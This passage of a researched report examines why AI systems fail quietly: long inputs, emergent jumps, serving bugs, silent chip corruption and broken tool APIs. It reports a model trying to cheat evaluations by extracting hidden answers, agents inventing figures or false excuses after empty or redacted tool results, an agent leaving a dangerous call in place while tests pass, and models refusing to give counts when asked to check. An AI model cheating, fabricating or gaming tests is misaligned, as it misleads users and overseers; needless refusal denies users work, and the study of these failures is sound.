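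The limits of the best agents have also become harder to measure. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated its frequent attempts to cheat, such as extracting a task's hidden answers.

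### Long inputs

A model can also become less accurate because its input is longer, even if the question is no harder. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on four tasks and found that longer inputs reduced accuracy even when a model could find all the relevant information and the researchers had removed every distraction.

As inputs get longer, performance declines gradually in some tests and abruptly in others. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) tested models on looking up values in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and most got rapidly worse beyond some tens of thousands. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) tested translation prompts with increasing numbers of examples. Quality typically peaked between about 16,000 and 65,000 tokens, then declined gradually in some setups. In others, particularly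 with a Qwen model, it dropped abruptly near the model's maximum input length. The models tested were mostly small or older, so the exact lengths don't carry over to the leading systems of late 2026.

The cause of this failure, input length, is unusually easy to measure in advance because a harness can count the tokens in a request before the model starts to answer. An operator who has tested the model at several lengths knows roughly where accuracy begins to fall, and can have the harness split or refuse longer requests. The operator needs correct answers to check against only during the test, but has to repeat the test for every new model.

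### Jumps between models and during training

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Models typically did no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

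Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains that a score such as x^n can make steady progress in x look like a sudden leap. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. As its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), measures such as the probability a model gives to the right token improve smoothly and predictably with scale.

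A smooth measure can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that the probability of the right option is the wrong measure for multiple-choice questions, because the model has to tell the right option from the wrong ones. If a model raises the probability of all four options from 1% to 10%, the right answer becomes ten times as likely, but the model is still guessing. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts that the same researchers found that abilities appear once the training loss falls to a certain level, and that this tipping point remains even with continuous measures.

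A jump can be predictable and still matter. Someone who needs a five-digit account number has no use for four correct digits, so the jump from 3% to 77% matters to them. A developer who tracked accuracy per digit could still have predicted it.

Some measures of a network's internal workings also change before its behavior does. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes grokking, the delayed jump from memorizing examples to solving new ones, in small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face). Researchers worked out the method a trained network used, then looked for it in earlier saved versions. The circuit that carried out the method had grown gradually while accuracy on new examples was still near chance.

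This is a real precursor, but people found it in hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and apply them to earlier versions of the model. The measure might work for the next network that learns the same task, but a developer who doesn't know which ability will emerge doesn't know which circuit to watch. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a theory should predict both the hidden progress and when the visible jump will occur.

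Grokking is also a gain in ability, and there is less evidence that sudden losses have precursors. In the K2-Horizon training run described earlier, scores fell sharply at one checkpoint, but the training loss did not reflect the drop.

### When a finer measure gives a warning

Step accuracy can reveal a coming cliff if steps already fail at a measurable rate and somebody grades them within the full task. Suppose an agent processes 200 invoices in one run. Grading the 10th, 50th and 150th invoice across many such runs would show whether accuracy falls during a run, which a separate test on single invoices would miss. Zhao similarly recommends that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

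If errors build up unseen to a threshold, every graded step will be right until shortly before the collapse, so the operator has to test longer tasks than users currently submit. In the threshold column of the table above, a system that succeeds on 94% of 50-step tasks would succeed on only 50% at 100 steps and 16% at 200. An operator who ran those tests would have a warning for as long as users kept to 50 steps, because the system reaches this kind of cliff only when tasks get longer.

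Other cliffs stay sharp however finely they are measured, such as those at the maximum input length or when a model loses its code tool. Accuracy just inside such a limit does not predict accuracy beyond it. The maximum input length is a known number, so a harness can track how close an input is to it. Tracking length does not help when a task is harder without being longer, like the River Crossing puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three.

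## Faults in the software and chips that run a model

A model's answers can get worse even if its weights, its users' questions and the correct answers stay the same. A good deal of software sits between the user and the weights. It routes each request to a server, runs the calculation on chips and turns the resulting probabilities into text. Engineers change this software constantly, and a mistake in it can degrade the answers without causing an error. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two such episodes. Other developers have similar trouble. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), an October notice on the company's status page, announced an investigation without naming a cause.

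### Three bugs in one month

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025.

The first bug sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured some servers for an upcoming feature that would let its Sonnet 4 model accept inputs of up to a million tokens. From August 5, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers, for reasons the postmortem doesn't explain. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they distributed requests among servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished the rollout on other companies' cloud platforms two weeks later.

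The second bug was a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on August 25 to servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question could have a Thai or Chinese word in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on September 2.

The third bug affected the choice of the next token. To save time, Anthropic used a method called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens without ranking all of them exactly. Its errors were supposed to affect only improbable tokens. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the most probable token sometimes went missing, and had added a workaround. They later found that some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could give different tokens the highest probability.

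On August 26, 2025, the engineers deployed a fix for the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in approximate top-k itself, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). Anthropic undid the change for its Haiku 3.5 model on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12.

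Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, and says its engineers also tried changes on small groups first. None of this revealed the degradation that users were reporting. One reason the company gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it may still complete a test task. A test also can't detect a fault in a router it doesn't pass through. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production servers.

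The top-k bug was particularly hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A unit test of top-k might have caught the bug, but only if it used one of the affected batch sizes.

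### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in the harness. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's own tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort. A message in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

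The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. To make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's pause, engineers meant to delete the old reasoning once, but the software deleted it again on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with hardly any record of its reasons, and users reported that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

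This change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

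Of these three changes, only the deletion of reasoning was a fault in the sense that the software did something its developers had not intended. The lower effort setting was a deliberate trade-off, and Anthropic had measured the loss of quality beforehand but misjudged how much users would mind. The length limit falls in between, because the engineers wanted shorter responses but did not expect worse code.

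Users can't easily tell a fault from a deliberate trade-off, since both make the answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that some users suspected Anthropic of saving computing power. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. That may be true of the models themselves, but the company did knowingly give up some quality for speed when it lowered the default effort level.

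### Was there anything to measure beforehand?

In none of the six cases did the quality of the answers decline before the change. Each change took effect on a particular day, and the failures began as soon as a request met the right conditions. There was no P-F interval in which an inspection of the running system could have found a developing problem. Some of the cases did have an earlier sign of another kind, and most had side effects that a simple check could have counted from the first day:

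| Change | Period | Sign before the change | What a check could have counted once it was live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4, 2025 | None | Short requests arriving at servers for long inputs |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | None | Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions |
| Top-k bug | From August 26, 2025 | A related symptom in December 2024 | Cases where approximate and exact top-k disagree |
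| Lower reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | A slight loss of quality in internal tests | Reasoning tokens per task |
| Deleted reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | An error in the code, which reviewers missed | Reasoning blocks left in a resumed session |
| Length limit | April 16 to 20, 2026 | None in the tests that Anthropic ran | Scores on a broader set of evaluations |

The routing bug comes closest to having an early warning. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, and those failures were a warning to everyone else more than three weeks before the load-balancing change made the problem much bigger. But Anthropic describes a sudden increase after August 29, so a chart of misrouted requests would not necessarily have shown a rising trend beforehand. The warning would have been useful only to someone who treated any misrouted request as a bug to fix.

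The deleted-reasoning bug shows that engineers can sometimes find a fault by inspecting a change instead of watching the system. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but missed it with the older Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but the test used changes that Anthropic already knew were bad, and the company doesn't report how many harmless changes the reviewer would also have flagged.

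Even without a warning sign, an operator knows when each change goes live and can watch the system more closely afterward. A newly changed system is a little like machine parts that are most likely to fail just after an overhaul. This is one reason companies release changes in stages and keep the old version ready. But operators can't tell from the date alone which of many changes is faulty.

### How many test tasks it takes to see a drop

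If a fault gives no warning, the next best thing is to detect it quickly. Suppose a company runs an evaluation on the old version of a system and again on the new one. The old version passes a share *p* of the tasks, and the company wants to detect a drop of size *d*. Chance alone will make the two scores differ a little. If the company accepts a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed, and wants to catch a real drop 80% of the time, the number of tasks it needs for each version is about

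n = 15.7 · p(1 − p) / d²

The variance of the difference between the two scores is about 2p(1 − p)/n. The drop has to be 2.8 times the standard deviation of that difference: 1.96 to limit false alarms to 5%, plus 0.84 to raise the chance of detection to 80%. Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result gives 15.7.

For a system that normally passes 70% of its tasks:

| Drop in the pass rate | Tasks needed per version |
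|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 330 |
| 3 points | 3,660 |
| 1 point | 33,000 |
| 0.4 points | 206,000 |
| 0.28 points | 420,000 |

If the 3% drop from the length limit means three percentage points, a company would need thousands of tasks to detect it reliably. With 500 tasks per version, it would detect the drop only about 18% of the time. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks its evaluation had. Since only one evaluation in a broader set showed the drop, chance may have made the effect look larger or smaller than it was.

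The last two rows correspond to the early stage of the routing bug, when it affected 0.8% of requests. Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the misrouted answers were, but suppose the bug halved their pass rate from 70% to 35%. The overall pass rate would then fall by 0.28 percentage points. Even if the system had previously passed every task, halving the pass rate on those requests would lower the overall rate by just 0.4 points. In the worst hour, when the bug affected 16% of requests, the drop from 70% would have been 5.6 points, which a company could detect with about 1,050 tasks.

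A company needs fewer tasks if it tests both versions on the same ones, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. If the two versions get different results on only 10% of tasks, about 860 tasks are enough to detect a three-point drop. But a language model's results vary from run to run, so the two versions will often differ on more than 10% of tasks.

Comparing groups of servers is far more effective than checking an overall average. Requests on the wrong servers would have had a pass rate 35 points lower than the others, a gap that about 30 tasks from each group would reveal. When a fault affects only a share *f* of the traffic, detecting it from an overall average takes about 1/*f*² times as many tasks as a direct comparison. If *f* is 0.8%, that is more than 15,000 times as many.

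It is hard to know which groups to compare. Anthropic serves several models on three kinds of chip and through several cloud platforms, and a fault may affect only long inputs, certain batch sizes or sessions that have been idle. A company that made 100 comparisons, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would get about five alarms even if nothing was wrong.

### Users as detectors

In both episodes, users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by late August 2025, developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. In *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, Anthropic thanked users for "detailed community reports" that had helped it find the bugs. In 2026, it similarly credited people who had sent feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

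Users are in some ways better placed than an evaluation to notice faults, because they send far more requests and those requests go through the production servers. The routing bug was also "sticky", meaning that once one request went to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages probably did too. An affected user therefore got a series of bad answers instead of an occasional one, and was more likely to notice. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one misrouted message.

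But stickiness also made the reports contradictory, because many other users had no trouble. In both years, Anthropic at first found it hard to tell the complaints apart from normal variation in feedback. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, 2025, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Engineers also couldn't freely read the affected conversations, because the company's privacy rules restrict access to chats that users haven't submitted as feedback.

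A company may also be slow to believe its users. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company disputed the claim that it had lacked transparency. By its own account, it began investigating in early March but did not resolve all three problems until April 20, four days after it introduced the last one.

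Some users who complained also took measurements. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in her audit, though the symptoms fit the three causes well. Her method doesn't require known correct answers, so anyone who keeps an agent's records could chart the same behavior every week. It would have detected the change only after it had begun, and a different mix of tasks could also cause such a shift.

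Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. This figure is harder to interpret than the 3% drop Anthropic measured for the length limit, because it combined defects, security issues and completed tasks, and it may reflect several changes at once.

Complaints are also of little use when nobody reads the output. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in a conversation but may go unnoticed in an automated pipeline until several tasks later.

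### Chips that calculate wrongly

Even if all the software is correct, a chip can return a wrong result without reporting an error. This is called silent data corruption, and it is usually caused by a manufacturing defect or wear. Data centers protect memory with error-correcting codes, which use extra bits to detect and repair changes in stored data, but these codes can't detect a mistake in a calculation.

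Meta (2025), in *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable*, puts the rate of silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices. The rate for random bit flips, which engineers used to worry about most, had fallen to one per million. Corrupted results also rarely look wrong. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in a data-center GPU, a type of chip commonly used to train models. Only about 1% of the corrupted results were infinite or "not a number", which software can easily detect, and the rest were ordinary numbers.

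A chip fault that gives no warning corrupts a model's answers while the model is in use. During training, it can also corrupt the weights, and replacing the chip won't repair them. Such faults occur regularly in large training runs. Meta attributed six interruptions in a 54-day period of training its Llama 3 model to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that such corruption affected its Gemini training every week or two.

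The most detailed figures come from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitoring the company's training runs. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure.

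It is less clear how much harm undetected hardware errors do. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had rejected for calculating wrongly, and trained the same models on these and on healthy machines. When they trained models from scratch, the training loss was practically identical, but the weights gradually drifted apart. This drift may be harmless. When they further trained an existing model on multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty machines produced a model about as accurate as the healthy ones did. The answers also differed no more than if the training examples had come in a different order.

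In one case, however, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model scored 0% on a test where the healthy one scored 91%. On some other machines the jump came earlier and the model recovered. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately introduced errors while training small models, and likewise found that many errors shifted the weights without raising the loss. They could limit the harm from serious errors by detecting suspicious updates and repeating the most recent training step.

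A failing chip may deteriorate gradually, unlike the software faults at Anthropic. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's data centers. Tests before deployment had found only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Once a GPU began to produce errors, they typically became more frequent over time. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

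The usual readings don't reveal the defect. The defective GPUs had the same temperatures and clock speeds as healthy ones, and their memory error counts were unrelated to the corruption. There may well be a physical precursor, but operators have no instrument that measures it, so the first sign they can detect is a wrong result.

Companies therefore test their chips by running calculations with known answers. This is a failure-finding task in maintenance terms, like pressing the test button on a smoke detector. Meta runs one set of tests during maintenance, which covers all its machines every 45 to 60 days. It runs another set briefly alongside normal work and covers all its machines within days. A chip that goes bad just after a test can corrupt results until the next test.

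A faulty chip can pass a test because many faults appear only with particular operations and numbers. Lei and colleagues repeated the same small training run 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. Another GPU passed every test after a reboot but was corrupting data again a month later. Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. In Lei's study, the manufacturer's tests caught two of eight faulty machines, but these were unusually hard cases because all eight had passed stress tests before they went into service.

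Checking the real calculations works better. Lei's system uses checksums, which are totals that should agree if a calculation is correct. Training software also often calculates the same thing twice, so the system compares those results. When two results disagree, it repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle. The system detected all eight faulty machines, and in production it slowed training by 0.86%. Other checks later found one faulty GPU that it had missed.

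In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead protect the parts of the calculation where errors do the most lasting damage. This slowed the training of two small models by 1.65% to 6.76%. New hardware can also bring new faults. Meta recently added AMD's GPUs to data centers that had used only Nvidia's. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent data corruption among the problems Meta's engineers had to resolve before training failures fell to less than half their peak.

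Checks like these may let an operator use a chip's rising error rate as a warning. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) proposes comparing each GPU's fault rate with that of the whole fleet and removing a worsening GPU before it fails completely. Some evidence from ByteDance suggests this could work. Besides confirmed incidents, Lei's system gave 21 warnings about unusual numerical values. Eleven came from GPUs that turned out to be faulty, and six came from a single suspicious GPU whose fault the existing tests could not reproduce. At least one GPU set off a warning before the system confirmed that it was corrupting data.

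## Broken tools and agents that carry on regardless

Even if the model, its harness and its chips all work properly, an agent may give wrong answers because it gets many of its facts from other people's software. It sends requests to databases, search engines and booking systems through application programming interfaces (APIs), which define how one program can ask another for something. If a service crashes or rejects a request, the agent receives an error. But a service can also return a well-formed answer that is wrong, out of date, cut short or not filtered as the agent requested.

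### How a tool fails without an error

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four requests to a commercial people-search service. They were looking for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees, and varied only how they wrote the two filters:

| Seniority filter | Company size filter | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
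| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | none | 160,884 |

All four responses included a success code. The service uses the term "vp", and it returned a count of zero for "vice_president" instead of an error. It expects a comma in the size range, and when it received a hyphen, it ignored the size filter and returned 160,884, the same count as with no filter. A careful reader might be suspicious of the zero, but 160,884 looks plausible even though most of those people work at companies of the wrong size.

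Many APIs come with a schema, a machine-readable description of what each field accepts. If the schema lists a field's permitted values, software can reject any others, but it can't enforce a list that appears only in text written for human readers. Li and colleagues sent deliberately altered requests to services from 27 vendors. All 111 bad requests produced an error when the schema contained the rule, but 44 of 61 failed silently when the rule appeared only in prose. In 2,501 public API descriptions, only 15% of fields had any rule that software could check.

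Monid, an intermediary with which the researchers are affiliated, returned nearly all of the 111 errors. It checked requests against the schema before passing them on, so the result shows what such a check can do but not how the vendors would have responded without one.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, reported similar behavior in public research databases. They tried three kinds of plausible mistake on 15 APIs, and 11 failed silently on at least one. When they misnamed a filter, ten APIs ignored it and returned the unfiltered count. The worst was ChEMBL, a chemistry database, which returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, or 691 times the correct count. When they misspelled a filter's value, such as a year or date, three APIs ignored the filter. When they asked for more records per page than the API allows,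 six of the 14 APIs they could test sent fewer records without an error.

These figures don't show how often agents make such mistakes, but Li and colleagues found a situation in which agents made one in every attempt. One service accepts 18 names for a person's department, but its description gives only one example, "executive". In all 88 attempts, across twelve models, the model chose a name the service doesn't accept. After the researchers listed the accepted names in the schema, the models made this mistake in none of 89 attempts.

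The models made a different mistake when a list of options looked complete but wasn't. The description of a car-search service gave the options as "used or new", although the service also accepts a code for certified pre-owned cars. When a task required certified cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and got plausible results for the wrong cars.

### How a gap becomes an answer

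In one of Li's tests, an agent had to find people who work in information security. The service files them under "it", for information technology, but its description doesn't mention this. The agent searched for "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", and got no results each time. This meant only that no record had those labels, but in the final report such a result can become a claim that no such people exist.

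In 41% of the 94 runs that ended with zero results, the agent told the user that there was nothing to find. In another 12%, the agent made up a figure. One model wrote that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, without mentioning that the number did not come from the search. Agents tried a different value in only 11 of the 94 runs, and never found one that worked.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured how a model's response depends on what a tool returns. They asked a model for facts such as an account balance, made it call a tool, and ensured the tool never supplied a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value the tool's output couldn't support, or a false excuse for not giving one.

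| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An explicit error or timeout | 0% |
| "Success", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |
| "Success", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "Success", with an outdated or expired value | 18.6% |
| "Success", without the field that was needed | 14.0% |
| "Success", with no data | 8.1% |
| "Success", cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The model was most likely to mislead when something stood in place of the missing value, even just the word "redacted". Almost all the dishonest answers gave a value, and the model hardly ever added a caveat. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, so a current one may do better. But the contrast with explicit errors agrees with Kraishan's experiments, in which agents treated a tool error as a problem far more often than they did a plausible wrong value.

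Sethi and colleagues also read the standard instructions in nine popular agent frameworks and found that none of them specifies what the model should do when a tool fails. When they required the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded, the overall rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%.

A model can also turn an error message into a story, a kind of failure Wu calls "fail-plausible". This happened in the "platform crisis" digest from his assistant. A malformed character cut a request short, and the receiving software rejected the fragment with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The failure became silent only when a logging function printed that message in the results channel instead of the diagnostics channel. The model, which had instructions to look for themes across the findings, therefore received a series of error codes. Wu could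 prevent this by redirecting the diagnostic messages, without changing the model.

In another incident, the misplaced text was a system alert rather than an error message, and it ended up in the assistant's chat history. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software design, and the model responded with instructions for changing the computer's security settings. On another evening, the model received a list of research papers relevant to the user's project and announced a software release that had never happened. The papers were real, but nothing in the input explained why they were there.

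### Checking whether the parts add up

An answer with a missing filter may look exactly like a correct one, so inspecting it more closely won't help. Dip and colleagues have the harness send further requests to the same API and check that the answers are consistent. Items that meet a condition plus items that don't must equal the total. If N is the number of records the API returns, and A and B are two conditions, then

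N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose 300 tissue samples in a catalog passed quality control, and 90 of these are tumors. An agent queries the catalog for the number of tumor samples that passed.

| Behavior of the API | Passed, tumor | Passed, not tumor | All that passed | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 210 | 300 | 90 + 210 = 300, so the answer passes |
| Ignores the tumor filter | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 + 300 = 600, so the check catches the fault |
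| Counts "tumor-adjacent" samples as tumors | 120 | 180 | 300 | 120 + 180 = 300, so the wrong answer passes |
| Ignores the word "not" | 90 | 90 | 300 | 90 + 90 = 180, so the check rejects a correct answer |

The check misses the "tumor-adjacent" fault because the API applies the same wrong definition to every request. It can also give a false alarm if some samples have no recorded type, since the API may leave them out of both groups.

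The check also can't detect whether the agent sent the right request. Dip and colleagues replayed 60 requests that had led to wrong answers from real databases, and the check would have caught only eight. In 14 cases, the agent had left out one of the two conditions. In the other 38, it had written a different request from the one it needed, and the API had answered that request consistently.

### Warnings that agents receive and do not act on

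Dip and colleagues next tested what agents do when the check fails. They built a catalog of 400 artificial records and asked agents to count those that met two or three conditions. They then introduced six kinds of fault into the catalog's software, such as ignoring a filter or never reporting a total above five. Each fault persisted, so repeating a request gave the same wrong number.

Seven models with public weights gave wrong answers in 74.0% of the runs with a fault. When an early version of the check attached a warning to the result, the agents still reported the suspect number in 64.4% of runs. The warning did affect the agents, whose average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on healthy runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it.

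The final version of the check tested every condition instead of only the last one. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers under four policies, including results for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6:

| Policy | Average of seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Attach a warning | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
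| Attach a warning and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withhold the number | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

The open models apparently gave a number because they interpreted the task as requiring one. When the instructions allowed the answer "cannot be determined", most of them used it. But the rate of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across the seven models, so an operator couldn't rely on this for any particular model. Permission to abstain also didn't help without the check. When the instructions only warned that tools may be wrong and allowed the model to give no number, 73.3% of answers were wrong.

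GPT-5.6 Sol heeded warnings much more than the other models, but its accuracy on healthy tasks fell from 98.6% to 77.8%. When told to run the check themselves, the three GPT-5.6 models fell from an average accuracy of 92.1% on healthy tasks to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to give a count.

Withholding the number worked for every model because the decision no longer depended on the model. But it rarely produced a correct answer. The open models answered "cannot be determined" in 95.8% of runs with a fault, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The 1.7% applies only to faults the check could detect. On six new kinds of fault, withholding reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5% but also halved the correct ones.

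A simpler check did better on nine real databases. The researchers changed one filter name in the documentation they gave the agents, and 89.8% of the answers were wrong. They then had the harness reject any filter name not on the API's published list. Wrong answers fell to 21.0%, and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 70.8%. The check turned a silent failure into an explicit error, so the agents could often correct their requests.

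### Eight weeks in one production system

Controlled experiments show how agents respond to a particular fault, but not which faults occur in daily use. The most detailed record of everyday faults is Wu's account of his personal assistant, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs. He documented 22 silent incidents between April 9 and June 2, 2026. He counted at least 28 cases in which an error signal existed somewhere in the system but never reached a person in a usable form, and a single incident could include several such cases.

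| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system or another platform behaves unexpectedly | 1 | A command is missing on the Mac that runs the assistant, so working tools appear unavailable |
| The code relies on a false assumption | 4 | A program reads a model's output by line number, the model skips a line, and every later field is wrong |
| Software discards an error or removes its explanation | 5 | A service runs out of its free quota, but the alert says only "502: Bad Gateway" |
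| A model or a backup program turns bad input into plausible text | 4 | The "platform crisis" |
| Someone omits a step in setting up the system, or the system blocks a diagnostic tool | 8 | A new daily job never runs because nobody added it to the schedule |

The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the assistant saved notes in a file whose name had a special meaning in the surrounding software. The contents of that file made the model answer every message with a short acknowledgment code, which another program removed before delivery. The user got no replies, although each component was working as its developers intended.

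A person noticed about 70% of the failures, while the automatic tests and checks mostly kept passing. Sixty-seven of the 827 checks had not run any code for months. The tests were more useful after a failure. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and judged that the checks he added in response would prevent 13 of them from recurring.

The 70% figure probably depends on Wu's habits. He set aside half an hour a week to read the assistant's output as a user would. An organization whose agents write thousands of reports that nobody reads would notice far less. Wu and his AI collaborator also classified the incidents themselves, without an independent reviewer, and the record can't include failures that nobody has noticed.

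### Why the published rates cannot be compared

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave 150 programming tasks to seven agent frameworks, all using the older model GPT-4o-mini. They confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 valid runs, defining a silent failure as code that passed the available tests but contained a security flaw. In one case, the agent had to repair a program that allowed users to run dangerous commands. It limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The code still passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

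*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which several agents work on a task together. It reports that 75% of failures were silent, meaning the system gave a plausible but unusable response without any system error.

It would be wrong to conclude that silent failure is more than four times as common in MAESTRO's systems as in Bai's. The studies divide by different totals and define silence differently:

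| Study | Result | Out of | What the study counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 17% | All valid runs, including successful ones | Code that passes tests but has a security flaw |
| MAESTRO | 75% | Failed runs only | Vague or factually wrong answers |
| Dip and colleagues | 64.4% | Runs with a deliberate fault and a warning | Answers that repeat the suspect number |
| Wu | 100% | Incidents he chose to document | Failures that the automatic checks did not report |

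Suppose an agent fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, and 75 of those failures are silent. MAESTRO would report a silent failure rate of 75%, as a share of failures, while Bai's study would report 7.5%, as a share of all runs.

The definition of a silent failure matters almost as much. MAESTRO's 75% apparently leaves out empty answers, which made up another 16% of failures. A person would notice an empty answer, but a program might pass it on. Counting these answers as silent would raise the share to about 91%. Language models sorted the failures into types, and the results varied considerably with the choice of model.

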